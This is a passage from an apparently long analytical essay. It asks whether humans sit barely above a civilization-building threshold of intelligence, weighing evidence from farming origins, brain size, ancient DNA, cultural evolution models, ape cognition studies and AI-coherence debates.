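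The separate origins of farming limit when such a change could have happened. The first farmers in Mexico and the Near East had last shared ancestors tens of thousands of years earlier. Either those ancestors already had the ability to farm, or it evolved in parallel in each population. The first explanation is simpler. It would mean that the ability appeared before people spread around the world, in the first half of the glacial period, and then went unused for tens of thousands of years.

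Genetic evidence counts against one version of the story, in which a series of powerful new mutations transformed the human mind during this time. In his 2026 essay *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks explains that a strongly favoured mutation carries neighbouring DNA with it as it spreads to everyone, leaving a stretch of the genome with very little variation. He notes that such stretches are very rare in people today. But most complex traits evolve through small changes in the frequency of many old variants, which would leave much fainter traces.

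Climate may explain the missed interglacial instead. Antarctic ice suggests that each of the last four interglacials before the Holocene had a short, sharp peak of warmth rather than a long plateau. One Greenland core suggested that the last interglacial was also more variable than the Holocene, although a second core from nearby gave a different result. In a 2001 review, Richerson and colleagues noted that some other records pointed to a stable period from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, nearly as long as the Holocene so far. Carbon dioxide was not an obstacle, because its level was higher than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years.

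If the eleven known origins of farming took place over 8,000 years, farming began roughly once every 730 years. At that rate, 10,000 stable years in the last interglacial would have produced about fourteen origins. The rate would have to be about 20 times lower for there to be an even chance of none. In the hazard model with s = 0.5, having 114,000 fewer years of evolution would lower the rate about tenfold. A smaller human population, with fewer separate groups that might start farming, could account for the rest of the difference, or all of it. The absence of farming in the last interglacial is therefore not enough by itself to show that people then lacked the ability.

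If earlier people did have the ability to farm, humans are further above the minimum than the reply about the glacial period implies, but perhaps not much further. Even if people have been able to farm since their brains reached modern size 300,000 years ago, that is only about 5% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. The threshold claim would then be wrong about the exact level but roughly right on the scale of human evolution. A more serious problem for the claim would arise if other large-brained species, such as Neanderthals, could also have farmed in a better climate, because the ability would then be much older.

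### An explanation from diet

*How minimal is our intelligence?* explains the lack of farming in the last interglacial by where people lived, without assuming any later change in intelligence. A growing brain needs a fatty acid called DHA. The essay argues that early humans got it from fish in the lakes and rivers of central Africa, and that about 80,000 years ago a new gene let them make it from other foods. Until then, it argues, they could not leave the wetlands, cross the dry country to the north and settle in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land in the Near East where the best wild grains grew.

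Fossils contradict this. The skulls that Villmoare and Grabowski analysed include some from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco that are about 300,000 years old, so *Homo sapiens* was living far north of central Africa long before the supposed gene appeared.

The genetics is more complicated than the essay suggests. The FADS genes help the body process fatty acids of this kind, and natural selection has acted strongly on them. However, *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* (2024) reports that selection favoured different versions at different times and places. One apparent case of selection, in Native Americans, was largely an artefact. This does not look like a single gene that allowed humans to spread through the rest of the world.

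The essay also overestimates how many people foraging could support. It gives a density of one person per acre, based on the San people of southern Africa. That is almost 250 people per square kilometre, not far below the density of the United Kingdom today, and no foragers in a dry country live that close together.

Its account of what happened after farming began is more useful. People in the Near East were storing grain in simple stone pits by about 9500 BCE. By 6000 BCE they had buildings with raised floors and sealed jars, which could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. A town needs stores like these to survive a run of bad harvests. People seem to have spent the 3,500 years in between learning how to build them, and nothing suggests that they had to become cleverer first.

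The essay's argument from diet fails, but its main conclusion, that people with modern genes would not have developed civilization much sooner, could still be true. The arguments for it would have to come from climate and population.

### Brain size since the glacial period

If human brains were changing when farming began, the people who started civilization may have differed from people today. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled data on 987 skulls, from apes that lived almost 10 million years ago to recent humans, and looked for when the trend in brain volume changed. They concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They argued that people in large societies can rely on what others know, so natural selection no longer favoured an organ that uses so much energy. They compared humans to ants, whose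 brains have shrunk in some highly social species.

Villmoare and Grabowski objected that more than half of the skulls in the sample came from the most recent 100 years, and only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the shrinkage was supposed to have started. When they replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century, the decline disappeared.

DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives a century with one odd skull as much weight as a century with hundreds. Using a revised collection, they calculated an average of 1,458 millilitres for *Homo sapiens* before the Holocene and about 1,304 for recent people. Other researchers had found similar decreases in other collections, including one of more than 14,000 skulls.

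The reply makes a convincing case that brains shrank, since the loss appears in too many collections to be a quirk of any one of them. Its case for the date is weaker, and DeSilva's team accepted that their uneven sample might have made the shrinkage look more recent than it was. The date matters most for the threshold claim, because if brains began to shrink 5,000 to 3,000 years ago, they did so thousands of years after the first farms, and there is no reason to think that capability was already falling when farming began. Bodies also became smaller during the Holocene, which may account for part of the loss.

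### Natural selection since farming began

Ancient DNA shows more directly how people changed, although so far it covers Europe and the Near East much better than other regions. Among the hundreds of variants that Akbari and colleagues found to be under selection, those linked to immunity and inflammation stood out, and selection on these traits was more intense in the Bronze Age than before farming. But directional selection, which consistently pushes a variant to become more common or less common, accounted for only about 2% of the changes in how common each variant was.

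The rise in the genetic score for intelligence tests seems to be the result most relevant to capability, but it needs careful interpretation because researchers have been badly wrong about such scores before. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes how geneticists believed for years that selection had acted on height, until work in 2019 showed that all or nearly all of the signal came from differences in ancestry within their samples. Akbari and colleagues deliberately reproduced this error. When they left out the correction for ancestry, they found an overwhelming change in the score for height, which disappeared when they applied the correction.

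They also checked the score for years of schooling, which had risen along with the one for intelligence tests. The rise remained when they recalculated the score using gene effects measured in East Asia, where the pattern of ancestry is unrelated to that of ancient Europe. It also appeared, more weakly, when they used studies that compare members of the same family. The rise in these variants therefore seems to be real.

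It is much less clear what this meant for the people who carried the variants. Akbari and colleagues split the schooling score into a part related to cognitive ability and a part related to other traits, and could not tell which part selection had favoured. Hawks adds that a score built from living people may predict poorly in an ancient population, because the variants researchers measure are often just located near the ones that affect the trait, and the two may not have been inherited together in the past. Selection can also change direction, as it did in Iceland, where it worked against the schooling variants during the last century.

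Most of these changes came after people started farming, so they can't explain why farming began. Hawks thinks farming was a large part of what caused them. It brought new foods and diseases, and it multiplied the number of people in whom a useful mutation could appear. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) tested for selection in 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found that much of it was shared across regions. This is what we would expect if separate farming societies put similar pressures on their members.

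Skulls and genes also give conflicting evidence about whether the first farmers were more or less capable than their descendants. Brain volume fell by about one standard deviation during the Holocene, while the genetic score for performance on intelligence tests rose. The genetic score for brain volume stayed flat, so the shrinkage may be due more to diet and body size than to genes.

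## Whether the threshold is one of individual intelligence

A species could come closer to civilization without its members becoming better thinkers, if they copied each other more accurately, became more numerous or evolved better hands. But brain volume and genetic scores describe individuals, and Bostrom's word "stupidest" places the threshold on a single scale of individual intelligence.

Whether the threshold is one of individual intelligence matters more for the threshold inference than for the threshold claim. Being near the minimum is a reason to expect incoherence only if the minimum applies to the abilities that make a mind's choices consistent with one another. A species that barely met a minimum for population size or manual dexterity might still have excellent judgment.

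### How culture accumulates

Many animals learn from one another. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) cites a review that lists 97 cases in which social learning led to differences in how animals find food, including baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. Young rats, for instance, come to like a food after smelling it on an older rat's fur, though a rat could have discovered the same food alone.

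*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. The !Kung San of the Kalahari need to know which plants are edible, where to find them in each season, how to find water, and how to make bows and arrow poison. Boyd and Richerson found it more striking that the same human brain lets the Inuit live on the Arctic tundra and the Ache live in the forests of Paraguay, using quite different bodies of knowledge. Researchers often compare the process to a ratchet because each generation builds on what earlier ones devised. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human* uses this comparison.

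Whether culture accumulates depends on how animals learn. Suppose an early hominin discovers how to strike sharp flakes from a stone. Her companions spend time near her, and therefore near suitable stones, and some discover flaking for themselves. Biologists call this local enhancement. It can keep a habit going for centuries, but if someone finds a way to make better flakes, the improvement is lost when she dies, because all learners have to discover flaking for themselves. With observational learning, a youngster watches how the flakes are made, copies the improved method, and can then improve it further.

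Intelligent animals do not necessarily learn this way. Capuchin monkeys use tools in the wild, master demanding tasks in captivity and often have the chance to watch each other, yet good laboratory evidence suggested that they do not learn by observation. Many songbirds learn their songs by imitation but copy little or nothing else. Boyd and Richerson concluded that "intelligence and social life alone are not sufficient" for cumulative culture.

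More recent evidence also separates cumulative culture from intelligence. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review, describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where hunters and settlers had wiped out the original herds. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades their descendants migrated farther and farther in spring and became better at reaching high pastures. The review calls such evidence tentative, but if it holds up, a modest form of cumulative culture is possible in an animal that nobody would rank just below humans in intelligence.

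### Why it rarely gets started

Boyd and Richerson used two mathematical models to explain why cumulative culture is rare despite its apparent usefulness. In both models, maintaining the ability to imitate takes extra resources, such as more brain tissue.

In the simpler model, an animal has a probability δ of learning a useful skill by itself. In each generation, there is a probability γ that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. The skill is worth D in survival and offspring. Assume that an imitator watches one member of the previous generation and that learning by watching costs as much effort as learning alone. Natural selection then favours the first imitators only if the cost of the ability, K, satisfies

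K < δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D.

Once everyone imitates, the ability persists as long as

K < δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D ÷ [γ + (1 − γ)δ].

Suppose that 5% of animals learn the skill unaided and the environment changes once every 100 generations on average. The first imitators then gain only if the ability to imitate lowers their fitness by less than about 5% of what the skill adds, but a population of imitators keeps the ability even if it lowers fitness by up to 79% of that amount. The limits differ because only 5% of animals have the skill when the first imitator appears, while about 84% have it in a population that has imitated for many generations.

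The second model, which allows skills to improve beyond what anyone could learn alone, has the same feature. Boyd and Richerson called the obstacle an adaptive valley, because a species has to bear the burdens of imitation before there is much worth imitating. They thought a species would probably cross the valley by accident, when an ability that evolved for another purpose turned out to help with imitation. Their main candidate was the ability to understand that others have their own beliefs and goals, which may have evolved because it helped animals predict what their companions would do. They also mentioned walking upright and complex vocal communication.

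If they are right, a species' members might grow cleverer for a long time before the right accident happened, and could be well above the minimum individual intelligence when culture began to accumulate. Humans could still have only just passed a threshold of copying accuracy, and that threshold may be sharp. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the skill's expected lifespan, from 10 rounds of copying to 20. A small gain in accuracy therefore leaves much more time for improvements to build up.

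But copying accurately differs from judging well. A man can learn to tie a fishing net exactly as his uncle did and still be bad at deciding when to fish. If humans barely passed a threshold of social learning, their individual decision-making need not be at a minimum, and premise 2 would need some other support.

### Population size and the tools of Tasmania

Cumulative culture cannot be the whole threshold, because foragers had it for tens of thousands of years before takeoff began. One candidate for the missing factor is the number of people who can learn from each other.

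The best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians had lost many of their ancestors' skills. At Rocky Cape, there were 3 stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. According to Henrich, the Tasmanians had probably also lost or never developed warm clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs.

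He explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment, and the best of these becomes the next generation's model. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α measures how much copies tend to fall short, β how much they vary, and N is the number of learners in contact with each other. Skill improves only if N is greater than exp(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly easy skill with α/β = 7, that is about 620 people. For a harder one with α/β = 9, it is about 4,550. An isolated population of 2,000 would therefore get better at the first skill and gradually lose the second. This would fit Tasmania, where some basic stone tools improved slightly while more complex technologies disappeared.

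In this model, a less able species could make up for its weakness by being more numerous or better connected, so there is no single level of ability that a species must reach. If people become better at copying, so that α/β falls by 1, a population 2.7 times smaller can maintain the same skill.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and its account of Tasmania. People in small societies learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best expert available, and in simulations the effect of population size disappears if everyone learns from a parent of the same sex or copies whatever is most common. The only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have abandoned are bone points, which are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They continued to make woven baskets,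 seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make.

Even the claim that Tasmanians once fished is in doubt. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but Henrich noted a suggestion that the older bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. He replied that seal bones still appear after the fish bones stop, and that his argument did not depend on fishing.

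Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two found the predicted link, one among 10 groups in Oceania and one among 45 small food-producing societies. The other six did not, and several pointed to environmental risk instead. Defenders of the model objected that the critics had ignored evidence linking population size to rates of innovation. *Reply to Henrich et al* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) dismissed the "Tasmanian effect" as a red herring. The question is still open. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural* (2023) lists findings on both sides and mentions a suggestion that population size may matter more in food-producing societies than among foragers.

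The critics seem to have the stronger argument about Tasmania, since one abandoned, simple tool is weak evidence for a general decline. But the dispute hardly matters for the threshold inference, because neither side explains the Tasmanian toolkit by its makers' intelligence. Whether the cause was isolation, risk or something else, people with the same abilities can have very different technologies, so a species' technology is a poor measure of how well its members think.

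### Toddlers and apes

If humans were further along one scale of intelligence than other apes, they should do better at every kind of mental task by a similar amount. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children who could talk but were years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were 10 years old on average.

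Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, involved space, quantities and causes. In the social tasks, participants had to learn from a demonstration, communicate, or work out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
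| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that adults owe most of their other advantages to what these skills let them learn as children. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

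The contrast is less clear-cut than the averages make it look. A participant could succeed by guessing in 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing narrows the differences between scores. Much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks also comes from the demonstration task. Without it, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. And the children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that what distinguishes humans may be a broader ability to understand invisible causes, including other people's thoughts.

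The ages also complicate the comparison. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, while the children were two and a half and had most of their mental development ahead of them. Defenders of a single scale can argue that the study found beginners level with much more experienced animals. The cultural intelligence hypothesis attributes most of the children's later development to culture, but the study could not test this because it did not follow them as they grew.

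Good social skills alone are also not enough to build a civilization. Dogs have not built one, although Herrmann and colleagues note that they do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones.

Anyone drawing the threshold inference therefore has to specify which human abilities are near the minimum. The study also measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, which is closer to coherence than anything in the table. The children had more of it than the chimpanzees, who had more than the orangutans. In all three species, more inhibitory control was associated with better scores on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. So the social skills that most set humans apart seem to be at least partly separate from inhibitory control, and a species could be barely adequate in one and well above the minimum in the other.

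### Hands, land and fire

A dolphin with the mind of an engineer could not light a furnace. Copper melts at about 1,085°C, and no animal that lives in the sea can get anything that hot. Pottery, metal and glass all require fire, and it is hard to tie a knot or sharpen a stake without hands or something like them.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris emphasizes minds instead. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?*, he argued that other animals would never match human powers of introspection and abstraction, and would never understand irony or complex numbers. Speech gives his view some support. Ngo observes that parrots can form words easily, yet neither they nor any other animal has developed even a simple language, so a suitable body is clearly not enough. But complex numbers are a strange test of whether a species can start a civilization, since people farmed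 and built cities for thousands of years without them.

Making complicated objects does not require much thought. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals with limited minds and no cultural learning.

If bodies matter this much, the lack of dolphin cities is little evidence of how intelligent a species has to be to build a civilization. A sea animal could exceed humans in every mental ability that matters and still have no technology. This removes one reason for thinking that humans are the least intelligent species that could have built a civilization, but it does not show that they are far above the minimum. People had hands and fire long before they had farms, so the lack of either cannot explain why farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Humans might still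 be close to the minimum intelligence that a land animal with hands and fire needs. The threshold inference still holds in that narrower form if what people lacked before farming was mental and had something to do with coherence.

### Inventors and institutions

The threshold claim is about a species, but a few people make most inventions. If a civilization depends on its most able members, average ability may not matter much.

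A large population can make up for modest ability in most of its members. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able of 1,000 people is likely to be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the most able of a million about 4.9. The best inventor in a species of a million would therefore be as able as the best in a group of 1,000 whose average was 1.6 standard deviations higher. Real abilities may not follow the curve so far from the average, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

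However, an invention is only useful to a civilization if other people can learn it. Henrich's model includes both invention and learning. Each generation copies the best learner of the previous one, and α reflects how far ordinary learners fall short of the person they copy. If they fall too far short, an exceptional person's invention can be lost.

Institutions loosen this requirement by letting people learn different things. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* explains that a population has more skills in total when its members' skills overlap less, so a village with a potter, a smith and a midwife can hold more knowledge than one where everybody learns the same things. Specialization also carries a risk, because the village loses pottery if the potter dies without an apprentice. Vaesen and colleagues add that specialists have more time to practise, so they can master harder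 skills even though fewer people are available to learn each one.

Institutions can also supply some of the coherence that individuals lack. A locked granary protects next year's seed from people who would eat it in February, and a written contract holds people to what they wanted when they signed it. A species of impulsive individuals could start a civilization if it had such arrangements, and a species of very disciplined ones could fail without them. The average person's broken resolutions are therefore weak evidence about the threshold, in either direction. If civilization depended on a scarce supply of inventors, the minds near the minimum would be theirs, and premise 2 would have to be about whether people like Archimedes were incoherent.

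### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, accepts that humans crossed a threshold but argues that people can now understand anything that any mind could. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes cases in which a small improvement makes a system universal. An alphabet can spell words that nobody has thought of yet, and a universal computer can run programs that nobody has written yet. Deutsch thinks something similar happened to human minds. People can create explanations, and he argues that there is no limit to what they can explain. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can add speed and memory with machines.

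He also suggests that farming took so long to appear because people first used their creativity to work out and reproduce the customs of their group, which rewarded conformity and punished novelty. On this account, people were already fully creative, but their creativity produced very little change for most of human history.

Yudkowsky's distinction between carrying out a computation and understanding it applies here too. Deutsch can answer that he means the ability to create explanations, which is more than following instructions. That answer is hard to test because nobody has a precise account of what creating an explanation involves, so nobody can show that a mind either has this ability fully or lacks it.

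If Deutsch is right, humans are just past the threshold but also at the top in what they can understand. Premise 3 then loses much of its force, since a mind "far above" humans would differ from them only in speed and memory. Human incoherence would be better evidence about such minds than the threshold inference allows, but still not very good evidence, because premise 2 is about what a mind does, and a mind that can understand anything may pursue its goals well or badly. If it had a thousand times as long to think before each action, it could check its plans against each other far more often, but it could also spend the extra time finding excuses for its actions.

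### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different argument about apes in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay about how suddenly AI might become powerful. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology, in reply to the many people who cite the jump from chimpanzees to humans as a reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Making tools, doing science and building on others' knowledge are not the main things that help a chimpanzee survive, so a simple change might make chimpanzees much better at them without evolution ever having favoured it. Natural selection does not favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even when the group gains a lot.

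Ngo compared Christiano's explanation for why animals lack advanced culture, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, with two others. He gave it a rough 45% chance of being the main reason. He gave 40% to such skills being of little use to a species with less than human levels of general and social ability, and 15% to their being too complex for such a species to acquire. Against Christiano, he pointed out that many animals have evolved to help each other, often starting with relatives, so a lack of benefit to the individual should not have completely prevented them from sharing knowledge.

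Christiano's argument lends the threshold claim some support, because an ability that evolution didn't select for is likely to be just good enough when it first has an effect. But the argument also offers a rival explanation of human incoherence. People may be bad at long projects, such as writing a novel before work, because their ancestors' lives didn't reward such plans, rather than because their minds are close to some minimum. If so, distance from the threshold is a poor guide to coherence. A mind selected or trained for long projects might be coherent at a modest level of capability, while one trained for something else might stay incoherent far above the human level.

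Yudkowsky defended the importance of individual ability in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), arguing that chimpanzees cannot build nuclear plants because their minds are not general enough. A nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal's ancestors had practice in all of these. Human brains evolved for chipping flint, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, yet they can also handle these subjects. Evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes, so a fairly small change must have opened up many fields at once. Yudkowsky took this as evidence of an underlying general ability.

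Culture still requires such an ability. A learner has to recognize which neighbour is worth copying, see what the neighbour is trying to do and notice when the copy has gone wrong. Two of Ngo's three explanations, with a combined 55%, also make general or social ability a condition for advanced culture. The defenders are probably right that a species of very dull individuals could not have built civilization by learning from one another, however many there were.

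That is enough to keep individual intelligence as one part of the threshold, but not to support the threshold inference, because the abilities that social learning needs are mostly abilities to understand what a tool is for, what a teacher means, and why the last attempt failed. Salamon's would-be comedian has all of these abilities, yet he watches cartoons even though he could explain why doing so will not make him funny.

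## Whether standing near the threshold explains incoherence

Even if the threshold claim is true, it does not follow that minds near the minimum will probably be incoherent, which is premise 2 of the numbered argument. A species could reach the minimum by being very clever but badly organized, or by being less clever but well organized, and the threshold claim is no reason to expect one rather than the other.

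### Intelligence multiplied by coherence

A formula from the debate over the hot mess theory makes this easier to see. Sohl-Dickstein allowed that a smarter entity might be less coherent and still be better at getting what it wants. He suggested that its *effective capability* is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. A commenter who disagreed with him used the same product, and argued that the classic arguments about dangerous AI survive if the product replaces the word "intelligence" throughout. In symbols,

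G = I × C,

where G is effective capability, I is raw intelligence and C is relative coherence on a scale from 0 to 1. G itself is closer to absolute coherence. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

If takeoff requires G = 1, and humans have I = 2 and C = 0.5, then humans are exactly at the minimum while wasting half their ability.

| Mind | I | C | G |
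|---|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent species that wastes nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| More intelligent species that wastes more | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Far more capable mind, fully coherent | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Far more capable mind, as coherent as humans | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Far more capable mind, half as coherent as humans | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |

The three species in the table can barely start a civilization, yet one of them is perfectly coherent. One of the three far more capable minds is less coherent than humanity, even though it is well above the threshold, as are the other two. Minds above the threshold can therefore be more coherent than those near it, but being above it does not predict that they will be.

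Human incoherence is also still some evidence that incoherence persists. If a species at the threshold is equally likely to have any value of C between 0 and 1, half of such species would be at least as incoherent as humans. With 0.5 in place of 0.90 in the first earlier Bayesian example, a person who is 50% confident that incoherence persists becomes 66% confident after observing human incoherence. That is more than the 51% in the original example, but less than the 76% that came from assuming that incoherence at the threshold was unlikely.

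Because C cannot exceed 1, humans could at most double their effective capability by becoming more coherent. A mind with G = 10 needs at least five times as much raw intelligence as humans, however coherent it is. So if we learn that a mind is far more capable than humans, we learn a lot about its intelligence but very little about its coherence.

The formula is also compatible with the hot mess theory. If C fell in exact proportion as I rose, G would stay at 1 and extra cleverness would bring no benefit. Suppose instead that C falls with the square root of I, starting from the human values. A mind with I = 200 would then have C = 0.05 and G = 10, making it ten times less coherent than a human but ten times more effective. Sohl-Dickstein thought researchers could measure directly how effectiveness changes as I rises.

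### Two ways to repair premise 2

Civilization might require a minimum level of coherence, separate from any minimum for intelligence. Someone who eats the seed grain in February has nothing to plant in March, however intelligent they are. If takeoff requires C to be at least 0.5, and human ancestors had plenty of intelligence but gained coherence slowly, then the first farmers would have been barely coherent enough to farm. The reasoning is the same as for the threshold claim, and it would make premise 2 true. But it works only if coherence was the last thing missing before farming began. The last missing thing could instead have been a suitable climate, enough people in contact with one another, or the ability to learn from others, and the archaeological record offers more evidence for the climate than for a late improvement in self-control.

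Another way to defend the link between intelligence and coherence is to argue that humans haven't had time to become coherent. The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* asked why animals and humans are not strongly coherent if intelligence leads to coherence. A commenter replied that humans are the first species past the "civilization-building criticality threshold" and still have biases suited to the environment their ancestors evolved in. The commenter argued that people might have become properly coherent with another million years or two to adapt to industrial society, but they built computers first. The commenter also expected AI to be coherent, but for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

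In the formula, a change of surroundings can lower C even if the brain stays the same. For example, an appetite for sugar that helped foragers serves people badly where sugar is plentiful. The main reason to believe the threshold claim is that culture changes faster than evolution, and this difference in speed would then also explain much human incoherence. However, a species far above the minimum would have the same trouble if it changed its surroundings faster than it could evolve. Other explanations, such as layered drives, bodily needs and limited computation, do not depend on the threshold either.

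### Whether training selects for coherence

One separate argument for the strong conclusion, that far more capable minds *will* be coherent, is that training and competition favour coherent systems. The formula gives this some support, because the more intelligent a system is, the more its developer gains from organizing it better. Raising C by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the effective capability of a mind with I = 2, but it adds 2 to that of a mind with I = 20. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task the models can complete. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique from early 2026, found it ridiculous to suppose that AI was becoming less coherent while the whole industry was competing to raise that measure.

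But a developer who selects for results selects for G, and the three far more capable minds in the table get identical results. If raw intelligence is easier to add than coherence, training will mostly add intelligence. Coordination may also get harder as a system becomes able to do more things, which would cancel some or all of the developer's larger gain.

Another commenter on the critique suggested that such a system might be better than most people at most tasks but lose its way in any long project, because it had never learned to break an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. The commenter thought this possibility hardly mattered, since companies are deliberately trying to build systems that can handle long projects. If so, the pressure toward coherence is as strong as the market's demand for long, unsupervised work, and it isn't evidence about intelligence in general.

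*Contra “Strong Coherence”* questions whether selection leads to a single goal. It defines strong coherence as having goals that never change and always choosing roughly the action that best serves one fixed utility function. It argues that evolution and deep learning instead strengthen whatever behaviour succeeded in particular situations, and so produce many values that each influence decisions only in some contexts. Fear, play, friendship and love all helped mammals to have surviving offspring, yet mammals seem to care about them for their own sake. Evolution selected for reproductive success for hundreds of millions of years without producing an animal that cares about nothing else.

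This is a good objection to the prediction that machines will be single-minded, but it is weaker against coherence in the broader sense, which allows for many goals. According to one reply to the post, an agent whose values each apply only in certain contexts may still become more coherent as those values come to interfere less with each other.

The post also asked for evidence that real systems become more coherent with more training, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, have since looked for such a trend in language models. They also argue that among all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to some rule), the ones that optimize a fixed objective have measure zero, so a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* replies, in a passage written by the AI model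 Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English or can do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet training produces both. This reply is convincing because developers do not pick systems at random, but it leaves open how hard training pushes toward coherence.

Another objection is that becoming more capable and becoming more coherent take different kinds of work. People who want to become more capable study, earn money, and get to know powerful people, while those who want to become more coherent spend time reflecting on what they really want. Capability consists mostly of knowledge about the world, and coherence requires self-knowledge and the ability to change, so a mind with limited time has to choose between them. Children and language models also absorb a large tangle of habits from others long before they can examine them.

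Defenders reply that this describes a hobby, and that coherence in the relevant sense only means not acting against one's own aims. By that definition, most highly effective people are fairly coherent when they pursue a well-defined goal, such as making money. They seldom make mistakes that an equally able person in their position could easily have avoided. This reply is fair, but it covers only the pursuits in which those people succeeded.

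### Whether minds repair themselves

Even if training leaves a mind in conflict, the mind might settle the conflict itself. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, illustrated this with Alice, a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or find some other way to protect her plans. The two could also agree to become one new agent whose goals are a compromise. Both should prefer that to endlessly undoing each other's actions.

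Alice does not need to start with stable goals for this to work. At each moment she can see that she would better achieve her present goals if she stopped changing. Her human and werewolf selves disagree only about whose goals should become permanent. The man who gives up his novel every February is in a similar position. In January he would gladly keep himself from quitting in February, and he might manage it if he were better at understanding and changing his own mind.

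The example depends on each Alice being coherent by herself. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, asked what happens when the preferences themselves are incoherent. The tenant with circular preferences pays £50 three times and ends up in the flat she started in. An onlooker sees a loss of £150, but to the tenant each exchange was worth the money. It is unclear why the loss should make her change her preferences, when she could equally well ignore it because she valued each exchange.

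Grace showed that a single inconsistency in a person's values can make him indifferent between almost any two things, much as a single contradiction in logic lets a person prove anything. Suppose a man values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. He will sell two apples for $4, then buy four apples with the money, and consider both trades fair, so two apples are worth the same to him as four. If he values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two.

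From there he can judge that it would be better to become more coherent, or less. Grace asked why people should end up more coherent rather than less. She had the impression that they do become more coherent with time, but wanted an explanation, ideally one that would also apply to alien minds.

Real incoherence may usually be local. The tenant is confused about flats, but she consistently prefers having more money, and she can use that preference to judge her others. Grace was unsure whether an inconsistency always spreads to everything. If it does not, a mostly coherent mind has reason to repair its remaining faults, but a thoroughly incoherent one may not. Self-correction would then be a much stronger reason to expect small amounts of incoherence to disappear than large amounts.

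Repair also takes effort. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that an agent's effort is limited, and that it may get more of what it wants by acting with the mind it has than by reorganizing it. Suppose the mind with I = 20 and C = 0.5 could spend a year either working on itself, which would raise C to 0.6, or acquiring knowledge and better tools, which would raise I to 26. The first option gives G = 12 and the second G = 13, so a sensible agent would stay as disorganized as it is. The commenter added that agents with very large, open-ended goals would have more reason to organize themselves early, because the effort would help them later.

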